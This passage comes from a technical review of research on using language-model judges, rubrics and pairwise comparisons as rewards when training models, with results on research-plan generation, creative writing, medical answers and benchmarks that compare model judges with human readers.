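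The comparison with the same judge without a checklist is more informative, because the checklist did better on every benchmark without any help from an expert. In one example, a user asked for a Spanish translation of a greeting. Without a checklist, the judge gave 100 out of 100 to both a good translation and a garbled mixture of languages. With two criteria, whether the text was in Spanish and whether it was an accurate translation, it gave the good translation 95 and the garbled one 0. The judge surely didn't need to be told that a Spanish translation should be in Spanish, so here the checklist directed its attention without adding information.

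Other results suggest that the checklists contain some real information. When Qwen2.5-72B wrote checklists from the instruction alone, the trained policy scored 72.8 on FollowBench, compared with 75.3 when the checklist writer also saw weaker models' answers, though the two versions did equally well on InFoBench. Seeing how weaker models failed apparently helped the writer name faults it would otherwise have missed.

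The experiment also gives another reason to doubt that a judge's accuracy in comparing pairs of answers predicts how useful it is for training. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, Skywork chose the preferred answer 98.1% of the time, compared with 88.5% for checklist scores. Yet the policy trained on Skywork's scores got worse at FollowBench.

### Research plans and the papers behind them

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, obtained specialist knowledge without asking specialists to write checklists. They extracted criteria from published papers, whose writers had already worked out what their problem required.

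Llama-4-Maverick read each paper, picked out an insight, and described the problem as it stood before the researchers solved it. It then wrote 15 criteria for a valid plan and a reference solution. Claude-4-Sonnet cut the list to ten criteria and kept the best of up to three such sets per paper. The machine learning collection had 6,872 research goals for training, and similar collections covered medicine and recent preprints in eight quantitative subjects.

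One goal is to find an automatic way to improve the documentation that language models read before they use software tools. About half of its ten criteria repeat requirements from the goal, such as full automation. The others come from the paper, such as exploring a wide range of uses for each tool and comparing successive versions to decide when to stop revising. A generator that sees only the goal has to come up with these points itself. Because these criteria come from a single paper, a sound plan built on a different idea could lose a point. For example, one criterion requires trial and error that imitates how people learn to use tools, which is the paper's own solution.

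The policy, Qwen3-30B, wrote eight plans for each goal. The judge, a frozen copy of the same model, graded them using the criteria and the reference solution, neither of which the policy was given. For each criterion, the judge also listed any of seven general guidelines that the relevant part of the plan broke, such as those against vagueness, overlooked flaws and needless cost. A criterion counted as met only if the judge listed none. The reward was the share of criteria met, minus one point if the plan was longer than 750 words.

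The judge began with the same knowledge as the policy, so this comes close to isolating the effect of the checklist's information. Goel and colleagues measured how much the criteria from papers contributed, using a smaller policy, Qwen3-4B, with Claude-4-Sonnet as the grader. Before training, the policy's plans met 12.0% of the criteria. Training with only the general guidelines raised this to 20.9%, and training with the full method instead raised it to 29.7%, so the criteria from papers supplied about half of the gain. The test used criteria of the same kind, which favours a policy trained on them, but model judges that compared whole plans also preferred the full method's plans 63.4% of the time.

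Having the paper and the criteria did not guarantee a good plan. Llama-4-Maverick had both when it wrote the reference solutions, but Claude-4-Sonnet found that these met only 24.1% of the criteria. Goel and colleagues blame vague summaries that left out important details. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate the reference solutions lowered its score to 3.4%, because the model picked up their style but missed more of the requirements.

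For the main result, 25 machine learning experts compared plans written by Qwen3-30B before and after training. Three experts compared the two plans for each of 100 goals, with 45 minutes for each comparison. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time, and gave its plans an average score of 7.89 out of 10, against 7.31 before training. When all three experts agreed, they preferred the trained model's plan for 31 goals and the original model's plan for two.

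The improvement was uneven. The experts usually favoured the trained model's plans on meeting the requirements (77.1% of judgements) and thoroughness (72.5%), but did so only 36.4% of the time on feasibility and 43.7% on clarity of execution. The model had learned to cover more points, and its plans had become more complicated.

The experts also rated the criteria and considered 84% of them at least necessary for a good plan. This supports the criteria on the list, but it is weaker evidence that none were missing, because an expert can rate each item without thinking of others.

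### How far the self-graded gains carried over

The scores from the judge, a frozen copy of the policy, rose throughout training, but from about step 120 they diverged from Claude-4-Sonnet's. Later plans contained superfluous detail that may have misled the weaker judge. On cost and effort, the judge rated the plans as more efficient over time, while Claude rated them as less efficient. The experts' opinion of feasibility and Claude's scores both suggest that the judge was poor at recognizing unnecessary work, even with the checklist.

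Goel and colleagues therefore used the version from step 100 for the expert study, relying on Claude to determine when to stop training. A laboratory training the strongest existing model would have no stronger model to consult, and Goel and colleagues say human experts would have to do this work.

No experts assessed the plans for medicine or the other sciences. Three frontier models graded them using the rubrics, and the relative improvements ranged from 12% to 22% across the collections. A policy trained on medical papers also improved by 15% on machine learning goals, and on the preprints it outperformed the policy trained on preprints. It could not have learned the content of the rubrics for those other collections, so it must have picked up habits useful in many fields, such as specifying controls.

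When asked which plan was better without a rubric, the judges disagreed about these fields. Claude-4-Sonnet preferred the trained model's plans only 29.3% of the time for preprints and 28.5% for medicine, while GPT-5-Thinking preferred them 55.9% and 60.7% of the time. Claude's preferences deserve less weight because on the machine learning goals it had agreed with the experts' majority in 50.0% of cases, no better than chance, compared with 75.3% for GPT-5-Thinking. Most plausibly, training improved the plans modestly outside machine learning, by less than the rubric scores suggest, but only a study with experts in those fields could settle the question.

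### Who writes the list

Physicians, careful annotators and published papers can all supply knowledge that a judge may lack. Most prompts come with none of these sources, so a developer who wants a rubric for each prompt will usually ask a model to write it. This is a production task, because the model has to consider everything an answer might need, pick out what matters and decide when the list is complete, with no candidate criteria to accept or reject. If judging is easier than producing, writing a good rubric should be harder than applying one.

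Chen and colleagues, who found that models judged single words better than they listed all the acceptable ones, also had models review synonym lists from a dictionary database. They had added wrong words to some lists and removed correct words from others. Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters caught 71% and 86% of the wrong words, but restored only 10% and 15% of the missing ones. A reviewer can check any word on the list, but to notice a missing word it has to produce that word itself. The 72-billion-parameter model restored 38%, partly by adding words freely. It also added an average of more than five unsupported words to lists that were already complete.

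The omissions affected training. A small policy learned to name synonyms and was rewarded for each word that appeared in an answer key written by a model. The key contained about half of the dictionary's synonyms and some wrong words. After training, 72.6% of the policy's answers were in the dictionary's lists, compared with 91.1% for a policy trained on those lists. That comparison favours the second policy, because the dictionary was used for both its training and the test. On number puzzles with exact answers, where the model's key contained 93% of the valid numbers, the difference was only 1.9 percentage points.

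When the prompt stated the rule for a list, the same models could write it as a short program almost perfectly. They had trouble when they had to work out the requirements from prose, as in the test suites that rejected most correct programs. A rubric writer does both kinds of work, since they can easily copy "no more than 500 words" from a prompt but have to infer that a walking tour for elderly visitors needs places to rest. Chen and colleagues did not test rubrics for open-ended writing, so applying their result there needs separate evidence.

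In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write rubrics for 1,147 pairs of answers, using only the instruction that each pair responded to. Each judge then chose between the two answers with no rubric, with a rubric it had written itself, or with the human one. Gemini 3 Pro was right 57.3% of the time without a rubric, 60.4% with its own and 82.5% with the human one. Across seven judges, accuracy was 22 to 28 percentage points higher with human rubrics than with self-written ones.

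The human annotators were better at recognising what the instruction implied, though they had no private facts about the tasks. The judges could use these implications once someone had written them down. For example, one user asked how much 120,000 would yield in savings over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to ask for the rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favoured an answer based on an invented rate of 3%.

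Sampling more rubrics did not close the gap with human rubrics. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32. Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4% with two criteria from the human rubric, compared with 58.0% with a full rubric it generated itself. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and more than half of the criteria they produced matched no human criterion.

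This gap is probably smaller for ordinary answers. Zhang and colleagues deliberately selected pairs of answers that mislead judges, including many where the worse answer was longer or better formatted. Some judges without rubrics did worse than chance on these pairs. A human-written checklist that focuses on the substance of the request is especially useful in such cases.

Asking a model to improve a human list can also make it worse. When Sharma and colleagues had a model expand their criteria with qualifications and examples, agreement between the judges and people fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56. *Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (2026) reports a milder problem in marking short school answers. Replacing teachers' rubrics with generated ones did not consistently preserve accuracy, perhaps because the model lacked information about which distinctions the teachers had cared about.

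A developer can test a generated checklist before using it. Chen and colleagues ran each test suite on a program known to be correct and discarded the suites that rejected it. For the Qwen models, this cut the share of correct programs rejected from between 58% and 81% to about 5% or less, but only 20% to 39% of the suites passed. A rubric can be tested in the same way, by using it to score an answer that experts already trust. Goel and colleagues included such a check when they selected their training goals, and leaving out the whole selection step lowered performance by less than one percentage point.

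Grading a trusted answer with a rubric can reveal unreasonable requirements but not missing ones. A gap in a rubric lets bad answers pass, whereas a gap in an answer key causes good answers to be rejected, and the trusted answer passes despite either gap. Finding a gap in a rubric therefore requires a bad answer that scores well, which may be why Viswanathan and colleagues' rubric writer did better after reading flawed answers.

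Giving the rubric writer more information also helps. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that models writing rubrics for HealthBench and ResearchRubrics prompts captured some of the general intent but missed the fine clinical detail. Showing them human rubrics for similar prompts brought their rubrics closer to the human ones. Gunjal and colleagues' policies did better when the rubric writer had a reference answer. A model that writes a rubric from the prompt alone can still focus a judge's attention, but if the same model also writes the answers, the rubric contains little that the model could not have worked out while answering.

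For writing, the advantage of human lists is less clear. *Writer-R1* (2026) gave several models feedback on their drafts, based on either human-written or model-generated criteria, and had a model critic score the revisions. DeepSeek-V3.1's revisions scored 0.855 after feedback based on Kimi-K2's criteria and 0.824 after feedback based on human ones. But human criteria worked better for another model, LongCat-Flash-Chat. The critic may favor the same qualities as the models that wrote the criteria. Human lists may also add less here because a story has few hidden requirements of the kind a physician could supply.

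## Judges that compare two answers at a time

Many questions about a story's quality, such as whether the ending feels earned, have no definite answer, so a judge that scores a story on one of them has to place it on a scale. A pairwise judge only has to read two stories and pick the better one.

### How comparisons become a reward

When the judge compares every pair of answers in a group, each answer's reward is the share of the other answers that it beats. For example, if the generator writes four stories and the judge's six verdicts all fit the order A, B, C, D from best to worst, the stories' rewards are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0.

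| Story | Beats | Reward | Distance from the group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D | 1.00 | +0.50 |
| B | C, D | 0.67 | +0.17 |
| C | D | 0.33 | −0.17 |
| D | none | 0.00 | −0.50 |

GRPO then makes stories like A and B more likely and stories like C and D less likely. If the judge wrongly prefers C to B, B and C swap rewards, while A and D keep theirs. The verdicts can also form a circle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If all three beat D, each gets 0.67, and the rewards only separate D from the rest. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found such circles in 7.6% of cases with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 judge and 10.8% with an 8-billion-parameter one.

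The average reward is always 0.5, because every comparison produces one win and one loss. A group of four excellent stories therefore gets the same set of rewards as a group of four dreadful ones. A win rate doesn't measure absolute quality, and a developer can't tell from the reward whether training is working. Yang, Chen and colleagues (*Tournament-GRPO*, 2026) therefore relied on a separate benchmark when they trained a model to write research reports. Researchers have used a similar reward for research ideas, with a model called Scientific Judge making the comparisons.

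### Why comparing may be easier than scoring

A judge comparing two answers only has to put them in order. It doesn't need the stable scale that good scoring requires, where a 7 means the same thing each time. Motwani and colleagues note that a win rate stays the same if the judge's underlying scores are all stretched or shifted, as long as their order does not change.

Scores also tend to bunch together as the generator improves. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe groups whose scores fall in a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 0.9. When they had the judge score the same answers repeatedly, its scores for one answer varied about as much as its scores for different answers. Standard GRPO divides each reward's distance from the average by the group's standard deviation, which magnifies both small differences and noise. Motwani and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits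 this division. With it, four stories scored 0.88, 0.87, 0.86 and 0.85 hardly affect the generator, because the best is only 0.015 above the average. With consistent comparisons, the best story is 0.5 above the average however close the four are.

Win rates do not bunch in this way, but they can spread out even when the texts are equally good. If a judge tosses a coin for every pair among eight equally good stories, their win rates still have a standard deviation of about 0.19, compared with 0.33 for a perfectly consistent ranking. So comparison helps only if it lets the judge detect real differences that it would miss when scoring the texts separately.

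Part of the benefit may come from the form of the reward rather than from better judgment. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) tested this with an image-generating model. Training directly on a judge's scores made the images drift towards a dark style. The drift was much weaker when the researchers turned the same scores into win rates by checking which image in each pair scored higher, even though this added no information about which image was better.

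The experiments on long texts mostly favour comparison. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on research questions, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. After 600 steps, the policy trained on win rates scored 46.3 on a benchmark of research reports, while policies trained with five score-based methods averaged 39.0. But by step 1,100, one of the score-based methods had caught up, scoring 50.7 against 50.6. These were single training runs, and the judge used in training also graded the benchmark. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on writing, a policy trained on rankings averaged 80.3 across three benchmarks, compared with 73.6 for GRPO with scores from the same judge. Models graded these benchmarks too.

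Tripathi and colleagues found a disadvantage of comparing answers in pairs. They rewrote the losing answer in each pair to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering without changing its content, then asked the judge again. The judge's preference flipped in about 35% of cases when it compared the answers, but in only 9% when it scored them separately. In another test, the judge was supposed to assess only formatting, and both answers followed the same formatting instructions perfectly. Separate scores were identical 85% to 93% of the time, yet pairwise judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases. Putting two texts side by side seems to make every difference noticeable, including differences that should not count.

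In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) found something similar when two small OpenAI models judged 29 closely matched pairs of answers. The models usually picked a winner, although their own average scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of ten. When Yagubyan repeated each comparison 50 times, an average of 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority.

These results are weaker evidence against pairwise comparison for fiction than for factual answers. An assertive tone has no bearing on whether an answer has three paragraphs, for example, but tone is part of what makes a story good or bad. A judge that responds to a story's tone could therefore be responding to its quality, provided its preferences about tone are sound.

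### What comparison costs

Comparing every pair in a group of N answers takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 6 for four answers, 28 for eight and 120 for sixteen. Scoring takes one call per answer if the judge reads the whole rubric at once. Many judges also favour the answer they see first, or the one they see second, so each pair may need to be judged in both orders, which doubles the number of comparisons. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, with eight reports per question, training took 88.6 hours when the judge compared all 28 pairs and an average of 11.5 hours when it scored the reports instead.

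Several schemes use fewer comparisons. *Writing-Zero* (2025), an earlier method for creative writing, picks one answer from the group at random and compares the others with it. This takes seven comparisons for eight answers, but it shows only whether each answer beats that one. Zhang and colleagues used a knockout tournament. They first compared seven answers with an eighth, which the model had written by always choosing the most probable next word. They used the results as a rough ranking to keep the strongest answers apart in the early rounds. The procedure takes 14 comparisons for eight answers. On travel planning, a model trained this way had an average win rate of 32.5% against a fixed set of reference answers, almost the same as the 32.9% it reached when every pair was compared, which takes 28 comparisons.

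Yang and colleagues even got better results from repeated small tournaments than from comparing every pair. Three repeats, with 21 comparisons in total, gave a benchmark score of 52.3, but four gave only 46.3. It is hard to see why one more repeat would make the reward so much worse, so differences of this size may be partly chance.

### Choosing the best of several stories

Motwani and colleagues ran the most direct test of the checking advantage in fiction, in a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML 2026. They first tested whether a model can pick out its own better stories. Qwen3-4B, a small model already trained as an assistant, wrote N stories for each prompt and compared every pair, and the researchers kept the story with the most wins. GPT-5.2 then compared that story with five others written for the same prompt.

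The chosen stories won more than half of these comparisons even when N was two, and their win rate rose with N. By this measure, both the 4-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 had a checking advantage, and the larger model's advantage was greater at every N.

### Adding one criterion at a time

Motwani and colleagues' training method, Rubric Curriculum RL, uses the same kind of comparison as a reward. The policy writes eight stories for each prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model judges them. The method needs no human labels or stronger model. The base model even wrote the 200 training prompts, by reading existing short stories and writing prompts that might have produced them.

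The rubric has 13 criteria, but training starts with only one, whether the story follows the prompt. Every 100 steps the procedure adds another, beginning with a coherent plot, believable characters and narrative tension, and ending with originality. The judge compares every pair of stories separately on each active criterion. The newest criterion gets half the total weight, and the older ones share the other half equally.

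At step 300, for example, narrative tension has just become the fourth criterion. It has a weight of 1/2, and the other three have 1/6 each. Suppose a story beats five of the other seven on tension, and three, four and two of them on the older criteria. Its reward is

1/2 × 5/7 + 1/6 × (3/7 + 4/7 + 2/7) = 0.57

which is slightly above the average of 0.5. The number of comparisons grows with the rubric. With all 13 criteria active, eight stories require 13 × 28 = 364 verdicts for a single prompt.

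Motwani and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds for judging criteria separately. If a judge weighs 13 criteria equally in one overall verdict, a difference in plot gets only a thirteenth of the weight. When the stories are closely matched, the verdict then carries about 1/169 as much statistical information about plot as a verdict on plot alone. This matters if the aim is to teach plot in particular. An overall verdict also carries information about the other 12 criteria, so the argument does not show that it is a worse guide to overall quality.

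Criteria are added in stages because of an experiment in which models were trained on one criterion for 200 steps. The stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality rose only until about step 100 and then fell, presumably because further gains on the criterion made everything else worse. Adding a new criterion every 100 steps is meant to change the target just before overall quality starts to fall.

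### Comparison with a static rubric

The main alternative was Gunjal and colleagues' method, in which the judge scores each story against the full rubric from the start. With this static rubric, the training score rose almost to its maximum, but the policy's win rate against the original model levelled off at around 55% to 65%. With Rubric Curriculum RL, the win rate kept rising past step 1,000 and reached about 75%.

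These win rates come from FictionBench, a test in which GPT-5.2 compares stories by two models. Motwani and colleagues also tested scores and comparisons with and without the schedule, which separates the effects of the two changes. The table gives each policy's FictionBench win rate against the original Qwen3-4B.

| | Scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria from the start | 57.5% | 69.6% |
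| Criteria added in stages | 55.7% | 73.9% |

Replacing comparisons with scores in the full method lowers the result by 18.2 percentage points. Without the schedule, the difference is still 12.1 points. The schedule adds 4.3 points when the judge compares answers but gives no gain when it scores them, so most of the gain on this test comes from comparison.

The schedule's contribution is small enough to be due to chance. One evaluation on FictionBench uses only 40 pairs of stories, so its standard error is about seven points, even though GPT-5.2 judges each pair seven times. Three runs with the criteria in random order scored 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0%, so the planned order was no better than a random one. Those three scores also differ from each other by more than the schedule seems to add. On a second writing benchmark, comparison without the schedule scored slightly higher than the full method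 (82.0 against 80.9).

The schedule may still help keep the stories varied, which matters because a judge has no basis for choosing between stories that are all alike. When the researchers removed the schedule, entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a model's word choices are, fell to 83% of its starting value within 300 steps. With the full method, it was still at 93% at the end. The model trained on the static rubric repeated phrases more often than the original model and sometimes inserted stray non-English characters. The full method reduced repetition.

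Training also raised the 4-billion-parameter model's win rate against larger models in the same family, from 12.1% to 40.0% against Qwen3-8B and from 1.8% to 27.9% against Qwen3-14B. When Motwani and colleagues applied the method to Qwen3 models of different sizes, the trained model's win rate against its own starting version rose from 54.6% for the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to 75.2% for the largest, with 14 billion. This is consistent with larger models being better judges of their own work.

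### Why comparison helped less with medical answers

Motwani and colleagues repeated the experiment on HealthBench, with 13 general criteria such as factual correctness and recognising urgency. The full method raised the original model's score by 14.6%, and a version that used scores instead of comparisons raised it by 13.4%. On a subset of HealthBench whose criteria several physicians had confirmed, the improvements were 25.4% and 23.9%. Comparing answers made little difference here, although it had accounted for most of the gain in fiction.

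Their explanation is that medical criteria are easier to check. Whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects is close to a yes-or-no question, so scoring each answer separately is already reliable and comparing answers adds little. Comparison may even introduce noise. If all eight answers list the side effects, a judge that scores them can correctly give them equal marks, but a judge that has to pick a winner may decide by tone or length.

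The schedule, by contrast, made a large difference. A static rubric with scores improved the result by only 8.3% on the full benchmark and 7.5% on the subset. Part of this difference may come from assessing one criterion at a time, which also made judges more accurate in Pan and colleagues' tests.

The full method, with its general criteria, also did better than training with HealthBench's own expert checklists for each prompt. The lead was small on the full benchmark, where those checklists raised the score by 13.5%, and large on the subset, where they raised it by 10.5%. But the training with those checklists used neither comparisons nor the schedule, so these results don't show that expert checklists are worse than general criteria.

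### Whose opinion counts as quality

In the story-selection experiment, GPT-5.2 judged quality, so any preferences that Qwen3 shares with GPT-5.2 but not with readers would add to the measured advantage. This effect would increase with N, and it might also increase with the size of the Qwen3 model if larger models' preferences are closer to GPT-5.2's. The pattern in the results therefore can't rule out shared preferences.

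There is good evidence that models' judgments overlap. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after allowing for those models' accuracy. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), two kinds of judge agreed with each other more than with human labels. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model judge strongly favoured AI-written stories, although it was not told who had written them and human raters did not share the preference.

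A general preference for AI writing cannot explain Qwen3's choices, though, because Qwen3 wrote every candidate. The shared taste would have to favour some Qwen3 stories over others, such as the most predictable ones. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, looked for this in two families of 7-billion-parameter models. They followed each family through the stages of training that turn a base model into an assistant. The models' own stories became more predictable, but their judgements of which story was "better" hardly changed. For an average pair, the data rule out a shift of more than about 2.7 percentage points towards the more predictable story.

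This makes one kind of shared taste less likely, but the same study found other problems. Training made the judges more sensitive to a story's length and to the order in which they saw the two stories. When asked which story was "more creative", the trained judges no longer reliably preferred a story to the same words in random order. One judge chose the scrambled version 87% of the time. Qwen3 is newer and may not have this fault, but a criterion such as originality needs testing before anyone trains on it.

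Motwani and colleagues' best answer to the problem of shared taste is a study with human readers. Three native English speakers with professional experience of creative writing each compared 500 pairs of stories, one by the original Qwen3-4B and one by the trained model. They did not know which model wrote which story, and the order was random. They preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. They also preferred it on each of six narrower questions, at rates from 61.5% for coherence to 66.5% for creativity. They showed no significant preference for longer stories.

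All three readers agreed on 70.8% of the pairs, so any two of them agreed on about 80%. Random disagreement pulls an observed win rate towards 50%, so the observed 70.5% probably understates the improvement a little. Under the simple model of disagreement used earlier for researchers' preferences, each reader would match an underlying verdict 89% of the time, and the trained model's story would be better in about 76% of pairs.

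Model judges also preferred the trained model, but by different amounts. On another benchmark, Creative Writing Bench, its win rate was 69.3% according to GPT-5.2, 65.4% according to DeepSeek V3.2 and 59.2% according to Claude 4.5 Opus. When Claude scored stories one at a time against a rubric, the trained model averaged 40.0 out of 100, slightly below the original's 40.8. So the same judge can prefer a model's stories in direct comparison without scoring them higher individually.

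The human study shows that training a small model on its own comparisons moved its stories in a direction that readers like, so the judge's taste probably has something in common with theirs. The study does not measure the checking advantage itself, because no readers assessed the stories that Qwen3 chose from its N attempts. Readers also did not compare Rubric Curriculum RL with the static rubric, so the evidence that comparing works better than scoring still comes from model judges.

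The original model's stories were also weak to begin with. In one example from Motwani and colleagues, a story about a former hacker on a first date, the original model repeats a passage about a card game almost word for word a few paragraphs later. The trained model's version avoids this but still ends by spelling out its moral, which one of the 13 criteria was meant to discourage. A judge that can detect repeated passages can improve a model that repeats itself, but improving a model whose stories have no such obvious faults takes finer judgment.

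## How well model judges match human readers of creative writing

The human study of Rubric Curriculum RL tested the judge only indirectly. A more direct test gives a judge pairs of texts that people have already ranked and counts how often it picks the one they preferred. Guessing would score 50%, and judges have scored from 42% to 82%. Much of that range comes from differences in who ranked the texts and which pairs the researchers kept.

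### Votes on Reddit stories

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) took its pairs of stories from a Reddit forum where people post stories in reply to a writing prompt and readers upvote the ones they like. In each pair, the story with more upvotes counted as the one readers preferred. Stories posted earlier have more time to collect votes, so the dataset included only pairs in which the later story had more. Each story needed at least ten upvotes, and the gap in upvotes had to be at least 25%.

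In the pairs that remained after these filters, the longer story was the more popular one 65% of the time, so a judge could have scored 65% by always picking the longer story. Fein and colleagues removed pairs until the longer story was more popular only half the time. This left 2,480 pairs for testing, all posted since 2023, and 43,827 older pairs for training.

The best off-the-shelf judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with Reddit users' votes on 73% of the test pairs. GPT-4.1 and two DeepSeek models scored 70% or 71%, and two small open models scored 58% and 60%. The researchers tried several instructions, some of which asked which story would get more upvotes, and used whichever worked best for each model family. The scores may therefore partly reflect how well a model can predict Reddit users' taste.

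Two kinds of judge trained on the older pairs reached 78% accuracy, about the same as Spangher and colleagues' text-reading model on Reddit fiction. One kind scores each story separately and is trained to give the more popular story the higher score. The other, a pairwise judge, compares the two stories directly. When Fein and colleagues trained a pairwise judge to write out its reasons first, imitating explanations by GPT-4.1, accuracy fell to 72%.

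The trained judges seem to have learned preferences specific to the forum. Fein and colleagues tested their best judge on five other collections of writing preferences, made up largely of model-written text and edited drafts. It scored 67% on one and between 47% and 54% on the other four.

The votes are also a noisy standard. Many of the less popular stories had barely more than ten upvotes, and a slightly different set of readers could easily have reversed a count of 14 to 10.

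### Pairs with the obvious differences removed

A judge could do well on some pairs just by noticing mistakes. Fein and colleagues read 50 of their pairs and found that bad grammar and incoherence explained few of the losses, but other tests of judges contain many wrong answers. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to remove such cases from their benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, which has 1,200 pairs in English and 600 in Chinese across eight genres, from fiction and poetry to advertising and reports.

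Twenty language models wrote the texts. A screening step discarded about 15% of them for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the prompt. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3, with 3 meaning creative enough to publish. A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least one point. The score gap was the stricter condition, because three people choosing between two texts always produce a majority unless some of them call a tie. In English, the preferred texts averaged 2.9 and the others 1.6, so the annotators saw clear differences.

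Most of the judges often disagreed with human readers. Four standard reward models, which output a score without written reasoning, matched the readers' choices 52.7% of the time on average across English and Chinese. Fourteen general-purpose models averaged 53.9%, with English results from 46.4% for Qwen-3-235B to 68.7% for Doubao-1.5-Pro. On English fiction, the general-purpose models averaged 53%. The exception was RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, a small reward model that writes out its reasoning before choosing, which scored 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese.

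Ying and colleagues' data only weakly support their suggestion that judging style and creativity may require this kind of explicit reasoning. Two other reward models in the RM-R1 family also reason first, and they scored between 50% and 63%. Among the general-purpose judges, reasoning ability had almost no relation to accuracy (a correlation of 0.08).

How a judge learns to reason may matter more than whether it reasons. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports that trained judges of Reddit stories were more accurate when they reasoned first, the opposite of the LitBench result. The gain was smaller for judges trained to copy reasoning, as in LitBench, than for judges trained by reinforcement learning. The 81.8% is striking, but it comes from one model, and nobody has shown what produced it.

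Length may have affected the results. Ying and colleagues describe the pairs as matched for length, but the preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the others 840. The medians are closer, at 962 and 792, so a minority of very long texts accounts for most of the difference in averages. A judge that favors long texts could still score higher because of this difference. The results also probably contain a copying error, since two of the standard reward models have identical English scores in all eight genres. Leaving one of them out raises the 52.7% average only to 53.5%.

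Agreement with the annotators varies widely by genre. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with them on 80% of English poetry pairs and 35% of English script pairs. AceMath-7B, a standard reward model, agreed on 18% of Chinese poetry pairs and 62% of Chinese role-playing pairs. Some of this variation is chance, because the samples are small. Judging from the percentages, there were only about 11 pairs of Chinese poems and 23 of English scripts, which gives standard errors of roughly 15 and 10 percentage points.

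The low scores on scripts are harder to dismiss. Thirteen of the 14 general-purpose judges scored below 50% on the 23 script pairs, and three scored 17%, which guessing would rarely produce. On those pairs at least, the models tended to choose the script that the annotators had not.

### Retests with newer judges

Chen, Dong and colleagues (June 2026) tested newer models on 263 of these pairs in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

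| Judge | Accuracy without a rubric | Accuracy with a rubric | Verdict changed with the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning first | 63.9% | 63.7% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 61.6% | 60.7% | 16.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 57.8% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.8% | 58.6% | 43.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 58.4% | 62.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 55.7% | 10.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 57.2% | 46.0% |
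| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 50.8% | 78.7% |

The standard error is about three points, so the table gives little basis for ranking the judges. A rubric made little difference for any judge except GPT-5.2. By contrast, on one collection of research reports in the same benchmark, rubrics raised the judges' average accuracy from 55% to 71%.

The last column helps interpret the others. If a judge changes its verdict when the order changes, it is right once and wrong once, so the pair counts as half correct. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did this on 62% of pairs, so to average 58.4% it must have been right on about 72% of the pairs where its verdict held. Kimi-K2.6 was far more consistent, but by the same calculation it was right on only about 57% of the pairs where its verdict held. A judge can therefore be consistent but often wrong, and a developer may get fairly reliable verdicts from an inconsistent judge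 by discarding those that flip.

*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) reports that six public reward models scored between 57% and 70% on LitBench. RM-R1-14B, from the family that produced the 81.8%, scored 65%. Li and colleagues also trained two judges on a broad mixture of preferences that included LitBench's training pairs. Rewarding a judge only for picking the preferred text barely changed its accuracy on LitBench. Also rewarding it for covering the points a human critic would raise brought larger gains, from 62.8% to 65.7% for Qwen3-4B and from 67.0% to 69.6% for Gemma3-12B. Both judges stayed well below the 78% that Fein and colleagues reached by training on Reddit stories alone.

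Neither retest includes the strongest models of late 2026, so their scores are unknown. GPT-5.2's low score is a reason not to assume that a generally capable model has good literary judgment.

The better off-the-shelf judges are about 70% to 73% accurate on LitBench, where length is balanced. On WritingPreferenceBench, where the researchers also screened out errors, the accuracy of off-the-shelf judges is mostly between 50% and 65%. Removing errors can't be assumed to explain the whole drop, because the benchmarks differ in other ways. LitBench compares writing by people using popular votes, while WritingPreferenceBench compares writing by models using trained annotators' scores and includes some genres that are not fiction. Nobody has measured the same judges on one set of pairs before and after removing the errors.

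Matched pairs resemble the drafts of a strong generator, so tests that use them may understate how useful a judge is for a weak generator whose drafts still contain obvious faults.

### Ratings of creativity

Model judges seem to match human readers less well in studies that ask for ratings. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, 115 people rated short stories on 11 qualities, and Llama-3.3-70B rated the same stories from 1 to 5. The researchers compared the two sets of ratings for 100 human-written stories using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Tau was 0.01 for surprise, 0.23 for creativity and 0.31 for elaboration, the highest of the 11.

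These numbers are on a different scale from the 73%, so the gap is smaller than it looks. Tau is the share of pairs that two raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.23 means the raters agree on about 62% of pairs, and 0.31 means about 66%. Those are ordinary scores for an untrained open model on LitBench, which uses stories from the same forum. Only the score for surprise is unusually low, at 50.5%.

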